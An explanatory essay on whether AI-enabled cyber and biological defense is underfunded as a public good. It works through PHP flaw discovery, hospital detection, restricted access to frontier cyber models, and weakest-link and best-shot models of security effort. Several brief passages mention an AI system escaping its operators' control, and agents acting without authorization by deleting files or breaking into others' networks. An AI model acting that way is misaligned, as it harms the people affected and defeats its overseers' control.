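# Underinvestment in AI-enabled defense as a public good

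## What AI-enabled defense is and why it may be underfunded

AI-enabled defense is any use of artificial intelligence to prevent, detect, withstand or repair harm from attackers, accidents, disease or AI systems acting without authorization. Examples include programs that search software for flaws, watch computer networks for intruders or look for outbreaks in laboratory data. Much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. A hospital that keeps hackers out also protects its patients, and a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. Economists have long expected buyers to underspend on such goods, including vaccination and flood control. Whether buyers also underspend on AI-enabled defense is an open question, and an urgent one because attackers use the same technology. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, describes how a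 low-skilled attacker reportedly used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with weak passwords. The report adds that defenders use similar tools to find flaws in source code and examine network traffic.

### Three cases

PHP is a free programming language used by 69.2 percent of the websites whose server language the survey service W3Techs could identify, according to Exame's *Fundação PHP diz ter poucos recursos para sustentar código essencial à web* (2026). In 2024 PHP's maintainers learned that when a request runs out of memory, the program jumps straight to its clean-up routine, which treats half-built data as complete. They could not work out how an attacker might use this weakness or settle on a fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), researchers at the security firm Calif began auditing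 the code with OpenAI's tools on July 30, 2026. Within two weeks they could show how an outsider might run commands on a server without a password. The fix took two months and came out on October 21.

For now, AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find, but people still do a good part of the work of fixing them. PHP's own maintainers led the work on its fix, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, and a security consultant interviewed for ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* points out that a human decided where the model should look. OpenAI claims in *Daybreak* (2026) that its models have both found flaws and written patches (software changes that remove a flaw) for major browsers and the Linux kernel, though it is describing its own product. A study of AI-written patches found that half don't work, according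 to the title of Bressers's (2026) interview with one of its co-authors, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

In a hospital, the task is to notice an intruder who is already in the network. A detection system first learns which machines normally exchange data, at what hours and in what amounts. It then flags departures from that pattern, such as an infusion pump contacting the payroll server at three in the morning, and combines several weak signals into one alert so that a human analyst can disconnect the machine. A delay of even a few hours matters. In February 2024 attackers broke into RSC, a Bucharest company whose software Romanian hospitals used for admissions, test results and pharmacy stock. Staff at a children's hospital were among the first to notice, a day after the attack began. Business Today's *No screens, no systems* reports that ransomware, which scrambles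 files until the victim pays, had infected 26 hospitals, and that officials took more than 100 off the internet to stop the spread. Most were working almost normally within five days, and nobody reported a death.

Other hospitals have fared worse. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. Some led to diverted ambulances and cancelled operations. AI detection would not have caught all of them. Rob Demain, who runs the security firm e2e-assure, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that most health care organizations lack complete data for a model to analyze, because much of their equipment cannot run monitoring software.

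Outbreak detection starts with a biological sample, often sewage. A laboratory sequences all the genetic material in it, reading the DNA or RNA without first choosing a germ to look for. This produces many short fragments, mostly from people and harmless bacteria. Software matches the fragments against known genomes, and a model ranks what remains. A sequence that grows more common every week would rank high, and so would a familiar virus joined to genetic material that would not naturally be there. Scientists then have to check the high-ranking sequences, because sewage contains many uncatalogued microbes and most new finds are harmless. If the threat is real, health officials gain time for testing and vaccine design, and almost all of the benefit goes to people outside the city that paid for the sampling.

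### The economics of a waterworks

Suppose a private company runs a town's water supply and is deciding whether to buy AI monitoring for its pumps and chemical dosing. Such a product is plausible, since *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) lists early warning of anomalies in industrial controls among the main defensive uses of AI. If an attacker shuts the plant down, the company pays for repairs and loses some days of revenue. The town loses far more, because its hospital postpones operations, restaurants close, and some people fall ill from bad water. The losses that monitoring would spare the town are an externality of the company's decision, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the choice.

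In a hypothetical example, the company can buy monitoring in steps of $100,000 a year and bears a tenth of all losses from an outage. The expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

| Step of spending ($100,000 each) | Expected loss it saves everyone, per year | The company's own share |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,500,000 | $150,000 |
| Second | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | $100,000 | $10,000 |
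| Fourth | $30,000 | $3,000 |

The company buys one step and stops, because the second would cost it $100,000 and save it $40,000. That choice makes sense given the losses the company itself bears, but everyone together would want it to buy three. Three steps is the social optimum, the level of defense at which one more dollar spent would save everyone together exactly one dollar of expected loss. Some attacks would still succeed at the optimum, since a fourth step would cost more than it saves. But by stopping at one, the company leaves itself and the town with $500,000 a year of expected loss that another $200,000 would have removed.

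A town that owned its waterworks would consider most of the losses from an attack when deciding how much to spend on monitoring, because the voters who pay for the monitoring also drink the water. It might still buy too little because it lacks money or staff. The Center for Data Innovation notes that state and local governments often lack the resources to deal with AI-enabled attacks. A shortage of money and an externality can both leave a plant unprotected, but they call for different kinds of help.

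Who gains from a defense does not determine whether a seller can charge for it. Economists classify goods by whether the seller can exclude people who don't pay and whether one person's use leaves less for others. An hour of a security engineer's time is a private good, because the engineer can turn away a client who won't pay, and an hour spent at one waterworks is not available to another. A service that pools warnings from fifty waterworks is a club good, because its operator can exclude those that don't subscribe, but adding a fifty-first member takes almost nothing away from the others. If the pump controllers run on free software and someone publishes a fix for it, that fix is a public good, because nobody can stop a waterworks from using it and one plant's use leaves no less for the next.

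The response to the PHP flaws included both kinds of shared defense. The official patch was free to everyone. The hosting company OVHcloud reports in *php2shell* that, for websites on its shared servers, it also fixed eight old versions that received no official patch.

Public goods invite free riding, which means benefiting from protection that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Each of the fifty waterworks gains from the repair, but each does best if another funds it. PHP looks like a real example. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for part of the language's upkeep, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Reuters' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. Exame reports that it spent about $784,000 in 2025, somewhat more than it raised. The flaws exposed more than 50 million servers, according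 to the internet-scanning firm Censys, cited in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026), so the foundation spent less than two cents per exposed server.

Two cents understates the effort, since volunteers and companies also contribute work. It is also unclear whether money alone would have closed the flaw sooner. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) summarizes the foundation's review of the episode, in which the foundation admits to management mistakes and to long indecision over how to repair the flaw without breaking other people's add-ons. Still, a team that small has little time to spare for a problem that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

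### Resources and reasons to spend them

The economics bears on a dispute about the risks of advanced AI. Pessimists fear that an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or a criminal using a capable one, could do catastrophic damage. Optimists answer that companies and governments will lawfully run many AI systems with more computing power, money and access than any rogue system or criminal can gather, and that these systems will find the flaws first and hold attackers off. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues along these lines and proposes equipping trusted defenders with the company's most capable models before attackers use such tools at scale. Advocates of defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up protective technologies, share the optimists' hope.

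The objection is that even if the resources for defense exist, someone still has to choose to spend them on it. A data center full of law-abiding AI systems does not protect a waterworks if those systems are writing advertisements. The reason to direct resources at a threat is weak when the benefit goes to strangers. A commentary in CyberScoop applies this point to AI companies. They have some reason to fund defense, because it protects their reputation and the software they depend on, but their incentive is to limit their own liability, not to secure the nation.

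Optimists and objectors can both cite the PHP case. As the optimists predict, a well-resourced company and its partners found a way to exploit the flaw, and the foundation has told Reuters that it has no evidence of anyone exploiting it before disclosure. But the maintainers had known of the underlying weakness for two years, and in that time none of the thousands of firms that rely on PHP paid for the work that settled the matter in two weeks. The right tools existed for only part of that time, so the delay is weaker evidence for the objectors than it first appears.

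An expert group convened by the US National Academies also leaves open whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the group expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, partly because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must cover them all. It thinks the balance could shift to defenders in the longer run, provided that investment and coordination continue. The optimists assume that they will, while the objectors doubt it.

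### Level, composition and distribution

People who say that society underinvests in defense may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The claim about the level of spending is that the total falls short of the social optimum. This could be because of externalities or because buyers misjudge their own risk. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, tells an interviewer in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that organizations keep old software because its danger doesn't appear in their accounts until something goes wrong. In that case, owners are ignoring losses that they will bear themselves, and better information might help as much as a subsidy.

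One argument is that firms spend money on the wrong defenses, whatever the total. *The Adversarial Discount*, a theoretical paper, models an attacker who picks the most rewarding target. In its model, firms spend too much on private protection, some of which just diverts the attacker to someone else, and too little on shared detection, where a warning from one place helps catch the attacker in another. Total spending could then be about right, or even too high. Nobody has measured whether the overspending or the underspending is larger.

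There is more direct evidence of a mismatch between finding flaws and dealing with them. OpenSSL, a free encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published vulnerability, but an expert had to read and answer all of them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. For software like this, spending another dollar on AI searching may well protect fewer people than spending it on someone who can judge the results.

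A country could double its spending on AI-enabled defense by buying better monitoring for its largest banks and leave every small waterworks as exposed as before. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They may have neglected security on the seemingly rational bet that attackers would not bother with them, but AI weakens that bet by making attacks cheaper. Four weeks after the free PHP patch came out, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked it, according to Censys figures reported by Cybernews. GAO also lists cost and a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles for defenders who want to use the new tools.

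### The questions in order

Three questions help determine whether a particular defense needs outside money or rules. The first is whether it benefits only the buyer, a group of subscribers, or everybody. The second is how each participant's efforts affect the protection of the whole group. Fifty waterworks on a shared network may be only as safe as the least secure of them, whereas one good repair to their common software protects all fifty. The third is whether the defense helps or harms others, since an attacker who meets a well-guarded plant may move on to the next town.

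Those answers show whether private buyers spend too little or too much. The size of the error depends on how large the losses they ignore are, and on what buyers already pay for and what AI companies and large firms already give away, because public money that replaces a purchase someone was about to make protects nobody new. The next step is to choose a remedy. A government could make the water company liable for outages, require monitoring by law, fund the shared repair, promise to buy a defense that does not yet exist, or ensure that defenders get powerful models before others do. The final question is whether the remedy worked, which is hard to answer for a waterworks because a year without an outage looks the same whether the monitoring stopped an attack or nobody tried one.

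## Sorting defenses into private, club and public goods

Whether buyers will pay for a defense depends partly on whether anyone can charge them for it. To find out, an analyst can ask whether the provider can keep out people who don't pay, whether one user's benefit reduces another's, and who bears the loss if the defense is missing.

In 1954 Paul Samuelson described goods that one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else, which economists now call non-rival. Richard Musgrave added the test of exclusion in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. The two tests define private, club and public goods, as well as a fourth kind, the common-pool resource, which anyone can use but which runs down with use. Ocean fish are the standard example. Knowing who bears the loss shows whether the person deciding has enough reason to pay, though it doesn't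 change the category.

### How clubs work

Samuelson's theory covered goods for one household and goods for everybody, but not those in between. James Buchanan addressed these in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), using everyday examples such as swimming pools, which rich families own and poorer communities share. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the pool's cost, as Essential Scholars (2023) explains, but also adds to the crowding. A pool of a given size therefore has a best number of members, beyond which the extra crowding harms existing members more than the newcomer's fee benefits them.

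The same calculation works for a service that monitors waterworks. Suppose it costs $1 million a year regardless of how many plants join, and its analysts handle all the alerts in one queue. Each plant that joins lengthens the queue, which costs every member another $100 a year in expected losses. With *n* members, each one bears a total cost of 1,000,000/*n* + 100*n* dollars a year. That comes to $25,000 with 50 members, $20,000 with 100, and $25,000 again with 200. The best size is therefore 100 members, though hiring more analysts would raise that number.

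If software cleared the alerts without any queue, it would be best for every waterworks that could use the service to join. A fee might still be the only way to pay for it, but the fee would turn away plants that could have joined without making the service worse for the others. A club good can therefore be profitable and still protect too few people.

Besides free riding, public goods face what Rosenzweig, in *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, calls the assurance problem. People who would gladly contribute hold back because they expect too few others to contribute for their own money to achieve anything.

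### Ten defenses

The placements in this table are judgments, and a different licence or price would move several of them.

| Defense | Can the provider exclude non-payers? | Does one user's benefit reduce another's? | Who bears the loss if it is missing? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own AI monitoring | Yes | Yes, staff and computers serve one network | The firm and its customers | Private |
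| A vendor's detection, shared across its customers | Yes, by subscription | Very little | The customers and people who rely on them | Club |
| A frontier cyber model restricted to approved defenders | Yes, by approving accounts | The model no, computing time yes | Users of the software that defenders would have checked | Club |
| A patch to an open-source library | No, under an open licence | No | Everyone who relies on the library | Public |
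| Maintainers' time for checking flaw reports | No, if anyone may send one | Yes | Everyone who relies on the library | Common-pool |
| Installing a patch | Yes | Yes, a technician serves one site at a time | The site and people who depend on it | Private |
| Published vulnerability records | No | No | Everyone who runs the affected software | Public |
| Published warnings from pathogen surveillance | No | No | People far beyond the sampled city | Public |
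| DNA-order screening | No, the safety reaches everyone | No | The general population | Public |
| Monitoring for AI agents acting without authorization | Only for protection of the operator's own systems | Little, once the monitoring is running | The operator and any outsiders the agents harm | Private and public parts |

A company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders by checking whether a requested sequence could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. This protects people who might otherwise catch the disease, but the company has no way to charge them for it. Screening may still look like an ordinary business expense, because each company checks only its own orders. Paying customers may get little from it except a delay, which is one reason governments consider making screening compulsory.

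Pathogen surveillance provides both a private good and a public one. Sequencing a sewage sample uses up chemicals and machine time, and a laboratory can sell that work to a single client. The finding that a new virus is spreading would be useful to everyone at once. If the client keeps the finding secret, it turns a potential public good into a private one, and other cities get no warning.

The category of a defense against harm by AI agents depends on where the damage would occur. A company that monitors its agents benefits directly when it stops one from deleting the company's files. When it stops an agent from breaking into someone else's network, the network's owner benefits without paying. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity gives the company some reason to prevent outside damage, but probably less than the damage would justify.

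### From a flaw to a repaired waterworks

Suppose the pump controllers at many waterworks use a free library to decode network messages, and an AI model finds a flaw in it. Making the pumps safer involves discovering, validating and repairing the flaw, then distributing and installing the fix, and no single party is the natural one to pay for all five steps.

Discovering flaws uses computing time, which is a private good because an hour spent on this library cannot be spent on another. It produces knowledge, which is non-rival, but the finder can exclude others by keeping the flaw secret. The finder can also sell it to the controllers' manufacturer, give it to the library's maintainers, or sell it to a criminal. The manufacturer, like any other large company that builds products on the library, has good reason to pay for the search because avoiding one emergency might cover the cost.

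Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it. Maintainers' time is rival, yet most open projects let anyone send a report, so that time can be overused like an open fishery. AI lets people send far more reports, but maintainers still have to read them. The flood of reports at OpenSSL fits this pattern. It seems fairest for the sender to validate the flaw by attaching a working demonstration or a tested fix. A project could refuse reports that lack one, though it would then lose some true warnings from amateurs.

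Repairing software takes skilled labor, which is rival, but the patch becomes a public good once the maintainers publish it under an open licence. No seller can recover the cost from users, so the natural funders are a foundation, a government or a group of large users. They need to pay for testing the patch as well as writing it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on software with nonpublic flaws, so that the models could not simply recall published answers. After a defense had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests. The tests were not independent, so this is not a general failure rate, but it does show that stopping the known attack is a poor test of whether a repair is complete.

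Flaws in some software appear to be patched more often than the free-rider argument would predict. *X.js* (2026) covers one class of flaw in packages for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. Of its security advisories, 70 percent had no recorded patch in the years up to 2018, compared with 6 percent in 2026. These figures exclude flaws that never reached an advisory, such as any still waiting in a maintainer's inbox. The median patch also grew, from between 17 and 48 changed lines in the years up to 2022 to 235 in 2026, though packages with many advisories account for part of the recent rise. Larger patches probably take more work to review.

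Each extra copy of the patch costs almost nothing to distribute, and a public download site can serve it to everyone. The site's sponsors are the natural ones to pay for this. A supplier can still charge for adapting the patch to old controllers that the maintainers no longer support. The adapted patch is a club good that the supplier sells to its own customers, much as OVHcloud did when it fixed old versions of PHP on its shared servers.

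Installing a patch is a private good. A technician at the waterworks spends an hour taking a controller offline, installing the patch and checking that the pump still runs. That work serves one plant, so the water company is the natural payer. Even a free patch needs someone to install it, which helps explain why so many PHP servers were still exposed weeks after their patch came out. If the company delays because the town would bear most of the loss, a rule or subsidy for the company would help more than another grant to the library.

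### Exclusion as a choice

The same defensive technology can fall into different categories depending on how it is offered. A detection model that anyone can download is a public good, and the company that released it cannot recall the copies. If the company instead offers the model through paid accounts, it becomes a club good, since the company can close any account. Countries also risk losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense and that suppliers or governments can revoke it.

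Computing time remains rival under any licence. A small waterworks with a free model still needs computers to run it and someone to read the results. But the resulting knowledge can benefit everyone, so ten companies that secretly search the same software library for flaws may pay ten times for one discovery. A single search with a published fix would cost them less and also protect users who paid nothing.

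Project Glasswing is a club built around a frontier model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations, among them Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Using the model does not wear it out, but it does use up computing time, toward which Anthropic pledged a finite sum in credits. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the members with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those companies, the members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

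Some of the benefit went to outsiders. People who use a member's software can install its fixes without joining the club. Independent researchers, who also had no access to the model, moved their efforts toward nonmembers' code. Those who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Those companies therefore gained some extra searchers, although these searchers had weaker tools.

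The effect on attackers is harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the members' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk takes this as a sign that members found flaws before attackers did, but attackers may never have used many of the additional flaws anyway. The comparison has other weaknesses, since Anthropic chose the members and the data don't show whether users installed the fixes.

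A model like this can find flaws for attackers as well as maintainers, so restricting it may not be wasteful, even if one more user costs nothing. The usual reasoning about non-rival goods works for streetlights because almost nobody uses them to hurt people. Suppose such a tool becomes free to all, and large software companies repair their products within days while small waterworks take months. During those months, attackers could use the tool to find waterworks to break into. Keeping it from them for that time could protect more people than giving it to every defender, which is the core of the case for restricted access.

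Exclusion also keeps out honest defenders, including independent researchers and foreign companies whose products people use around the world. And it becomes less useful as other models catch up. According to figures Mosk reports, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of models' ability to build working attacks. The strongest model from another American developer at the time scored 40.7, so outsiders were well behind but still had access to a capable model.

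Even a patch gives attackers some help, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. Withholding the patch would leave every user permanently exposed, so maintainers usually keep the flaw secret only until a fix is ready.

### Is cybersecurity a public good?

Some writers classify all of cybersecurity as a public good. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, claim that it has "the classic properties" of one and that private organizations therefore underinvest in it. They want the US government to build a Cyber Public Health System that would collect data, set standards and coordinate responses. They compare cybersecurity to vaccination, where one person bears the cost and inconvenience but the neighbors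 share the benefit. Similarly, they argue, a bank that holds off a hostile government's hackers forces them to develop new methods, which makes every later attack more expensive.

The claim rests on a faulty definition. Dykstra and Yurcik define "non-excludable" to mean that one party's use doesn't prevent another's, which is non-rivalry. Under that definition, a subscription detection service would count as a public good even though its vendor can cut off anyone who stops paying. The monitoring that the bank bought in their example is a private good with an externality, though an uncertain one, since the hackers might pick a weaker bank instead.

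Public health supports a narrower case, for spending public money on measurement, even though most of what companies spend on security is nothing like a public good. A dose of vaccine is a private good, because a clinic can refuse to give it and nobody else can use it afterwards. The public good is the lower risk of infection in a town where most people have had the vaccine. Much of what public health agencies do is also a public good, such as counting cases and publishing the results. Dykstra and Yurcik complain persuasively that nobody knows how many data breaches occurred last year. Reliable figures would help every defender, and a company that sold them would struggle to stop buyers from passing them on.

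Rosenzweig treats security as a bundle, in which firewalls are private goods, a secure network is a club good and information about threats is a public good. That is closer to the truth than treating all security as one kind of good, though even threat information becomes a club good when its owner sells it by subscription. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill also say in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (2025) that only some aspects of cybersecurity work like a public good. They point out that companies such as Microsoft and Google can protect billions of devices by improving their own products. An RSIS commentary (2023) compares the mixture to home security in Singapore, where the police patrol the streets but residents still buy their own locks.

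A society may also decide to treat something as a public good when it isn't one. Taddeo argues for doing this with robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly when it receives faulty or hostile input. In Taddeo's view, robust design is a club good because its cost limits who gets it, but so much depends on it that governments should help make it available to all. Taddeo opposes treating attack detection and response as public goods, because monitoring can invade privacy and striking back can escalate a conflict. These are good reasons to limit who may monitor whom, but they don't affect whether a published warning is non-rival.

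### Common sorting errors

Sorting defenses by owner is a common error. A city's firewall protects only the city's network, even though taxpayers bought it, while a private company's patch can be a public good. A proposal probably makes this error if it names the agency that would run the defense but doesn't say who could use it without paying.

An externality is also easy to mistake for a public good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbor's orchard, which benefits the neighbor but does not make the bees a public good. In security, people often make this mistake when they list the many people at risk and then ask the government to supply the defense itself. If a hospital could buy the monitoring but has too little reason to, changing its incentives may cost less than having the government supply it. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic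 Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, points out that uncoordinated spending on private security goods such as locks and safes can produce too much security rather than too little, so a grant for more of them could make things worse.

A defense that is free to use can still be a club good with a price of zero if the provider can exclude users. The test is what users would have left if the provider closed their accounts. Users of an open-source scanner would still have their copies, while users of a donated frontier model would know about the flaws they had already found but could no longer use the model to look for more.

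Programs that treat finding and fixing vulnerabilities as a single good tend to produce a backlog. The shortage is in validation if reports sit unread for months, and in the waterworks' capacity to install patches if a patch is out but few of them have installed it.

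## Working out how far private effort falls short

The gap between private effort and the social optimum can be anywhere from zero to most of the effort needed, depending partly on how the participants' efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares the usual case, in which contributions add up, with two others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies all three to computer systems and explains them using the example of city walls.

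If a city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, protection depends on total effort. If the wall is uneven and attackers climb over its lowest stretch, protection depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, protection depends on the best shot.

### Varian's model

In Varian's model, several organizations rely on one system, and each decides how much effort to put into keeping it working. The expected payoff to organization *i* is

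P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the organization's own effort and cᵢ is the cost per unit of effort. F combines everyone's efforts into a single number, P(F) is the probability that the system holds, and vᵢ is the organization's gain if it does, which can be an avoided loss.

| Form | How efforts combine | Where private effort stops | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | F = x₁ + … + xₙ | vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ for the organization with the highest vᵢ/cᵢ | (v₁ + … + vₙ)P′(F) = the lowest c |
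| Weakest link | F = the smallest x | At best, vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ for the organization with the lowest vᵢ/cᵢ | (v₁ + … + vₙ)P′(F) = c₁ + … + cₙ |
| Best shot | F = the largest x | As for total effort | As for total effort |

P′ is the slope of P, the extra probability gained from one more unit of effort. Varian assumes that it shrinks as effort grows. The equations in the last two columns are first-order conditions, which mark the point where the benefit of another unit of effort equals its cost. The private condition includes only one organization's benefit, while the social condition includes everyone's.

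Under total effort, the organization that gets the most benefit per dollar does all the work. Once it has done as much as it wants, another unit of effort is worth less to each of the others than it would cost them, so they contribute nothing. The organization doing the work may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. A bank with a great deal to lose, for example, might pay for security that a software company could have supplied for less. Varian also works out which fines and liability rules would correct the shortfall.

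In the weakest-link case, the system improves only when everyone does, so the social condition adds up everyone's costs. The others will do no more than the most reluctant member, because effort beyond that member's level brings them no benefit.

### Ten organizations and one shared system

In an invented example, ten organizations each lose $10 million if a shared system fails. A unit of effort costs $1 million, the organizations' efforts add up to X units, and the system holds with probability 1 − e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. With no effort the system is sure to fail, and each added unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The slope P′ and the chance of failure are both e^(−X) in this example.

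An organization looking after itself stops when 10 × e^(−X) = 1, so X is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. For the ten together, the condition is 100 × e^(−X) = 1, so X is 4.61.

| | Total effort | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of effort | Loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private choice | 2.30 units | 10% | $10.0m | $2.3m | $12.3m |
| Social optimum | 4.61 units | 1% | $1.0m | $4.6m | $5.6m |

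The ten organizations do half as much as they should and run ten times the risk they would at the optimum. A bigger group would fall further short. With twenty such organizations, the optimum would be 5.30 units, but private effort would stay at 2.30 because each organization would still weigh only its own $10 million against the cost.

Outside help can crowd out private effort. If a government does two units of the work itself, the organizations cut their own effort by two units and the total stays at 2.30. To reach the optimum this way, the government would have to do all 4.61 units. It could instead subsidize each unit, but at the optimum one more unit saves the organization doing the work only $0.1 million, so the subsidy would have to cover $0.9 million of the $1 million cost.

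These figures assume that the ten know the odds, care only about average losses, and choose once without making an agreement. They could jointly pay for the optimum at about $460,000 each, though each would be tempted to stay out. Harrison and Hirshleifer point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so actual effort might well exceed 2.30. But the optimum of 4.61 is too low if outsiders also lose, as a hospital's patients would. A different curve for P would change the size of the gap but not its direction.

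The example also treats the threat as fixed. In a short extension, Varian adds an attacker whose effort offsets the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. AI that lowers the cost of attacking could therefore force a defender that now needs little effort to make the maximum effort.

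### One expensive weak link

Now suppose the ten organizations share a network that an attacker can enter through any of them. Each has to secure its own site, and the chance that the network keeps attackers out is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort among the ten. Nine still pay $1 million per unit of effort, but the tenth has old equipment and pays $5 million.

The tenth member stops when 10 × e^(−x) = 5, at 0.69 units. The other nine would each go up to 2.30 units, but they have no reason to do more than the tenth. In the best private outcome, all ten therefore do 0.69 units and the network has a 50 percent chance of failing.

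Raising everyone's effort by one unit costs $14 million, so the social optimum is where 100 × e^(−x) = 14. That gives 1.97 units each and a 14 percent chance of failure. Expected loss plus cost falls from $59.7 million to $41.5 million. The optimum is riskier than in the total-effort example because safety costs more when everyone has to pay for it separately.

Subsidizing the tenth member alone is enough to bring all ten members to 1.97 units. At that level, another unit is worth $1.4 million to the tenth member but costs it $5 million, so the subsidy must be $3.6 million a unit, or about $7.1 million in total. The other nine need no subsidy because they were willing to do up to 2.30 units. Paying only for the tenth member's effort beyond the first 0.69 units would reduce the total to $4.6 million, but the funder would need to know how much that member would have done anyway.

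The other nine members could pay the $7.1 million subsidy themselves. Each gains about $2.3 million from the tenth member's improvement, and an equal share would cost each less than $0.8 million. But none gains enough to pay the whole subsidy alone, so they may all wait for somebody else to pay. A network operator that can add the subsidy to everyone's fees would solve this more easily than a government could.

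The calculation also assumes that the tenth member has to stay connected. If the operator can split it off at no cost, the nine raise their effort to 2.30 units and the tenth runs its own system at 0.69. Loss plus cost for all ten is then $38.2 million, lower than with the subsidy. Splitting the network is the better choice if it costs less than about $3.3 million, including what the members lose by being separated.

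A funder will rarely know the tenth member's real costs, and that member has a reason to exaggerate them. Private information about costs is a problem even without a subsidy. Barbieri and Malueg find in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when members know only their own costs, even the best voluntary outcome is inefficient.

### Coordination for equals, one provider for the best shot

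If all ten members of the network paid $1 million a unit, there would be no gap to subsidize. Each would be willing to buy up to 2.30 units, which is also the solution to the social condition, 100 × e^(−x) = 10. When everyone improves, each member gets a tenth of the benefit and pays a tenth of the cost, so the level that is best for the member is also best for the group.

The members may still get stuck at a lower level. If all ten do half a unit, the chance of failure is 61 percent. A member that does more on its own spends money without lowering that chance, because the other nine are still doing half a unit. Half a unit each is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by changing its level alone. The same is true of every other shared level from zero up to 2.30. Expected loss plus cost is $65.7 million at half a unit, compared with $33 million at 2.30.

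A partial subsidy doesn't solve this, because a member who invests alone still wastes money, even at a discount. The members need a reason to expect the others to invest, such as a common standard with inspections. Acting in turn would also work, since Varian shows that only the best equilibrium remains when each member can see what the earlier ones did. Hirshleifer concludes that the shortfall is milder than in the standard case when protection depends on the weakest link, and experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer support this. But the members have to be alike, and one member with old equipment is enough to make funding necessary again.

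Best-shot defenses need concentrated funding. Suppose ten teams are trying to repair the same flaw, and users will install only the best patch. A budget of $4.6 million split evenly buys each team 0.46 units. On the same curve as before, the chance of failure is 63 percent with the even split and 1 percent if one team gets the whole budget.

Hirshleifer finds that private effort falls further short for best-shot defenses than for total-effort ones, while in Varian's model the two shortfalls are equal. This is probably because Varian assumes each organization has a constant cost per unit of effort, so one organization makes all the effort in both cases. If the cost per unit instead rose as an organization did more, several organizations would share the work under total effort, and their contributions would add up. Under best shot, all but one of those contributions would be wasted.

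The case for a single provider weakens when nobody knows which approach will work. If two vaccine designs each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. A funder might then pay for several attempts, as long as each is large enough to succeed.

### Tipping a group into protection

In Varian's model, organizations choose how much effort to make, but many security decisions are closer to yes or no. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study airlines that must decide whether to screen the bags they check in. A bomb can also arrive in a bag transferred from another airline, and there is no time to screen transferred bags again.

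In an example with two airlines, screening costs $185 a trip and an explosion costs $1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of a bomb from its own bags and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline.

| | If the other airline screens | If the other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of screening | $185 | $285 |
| Expected cost of not screening | $200 | $280 |

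Each airline does best by copying the other, so they can both end up screening, at a cost of $185 each, or both not screening, at $280 each. Screening is worth less to an airline when the other doesn't screen, because a bomb transferred from the other airline may destroy its plane anyway.

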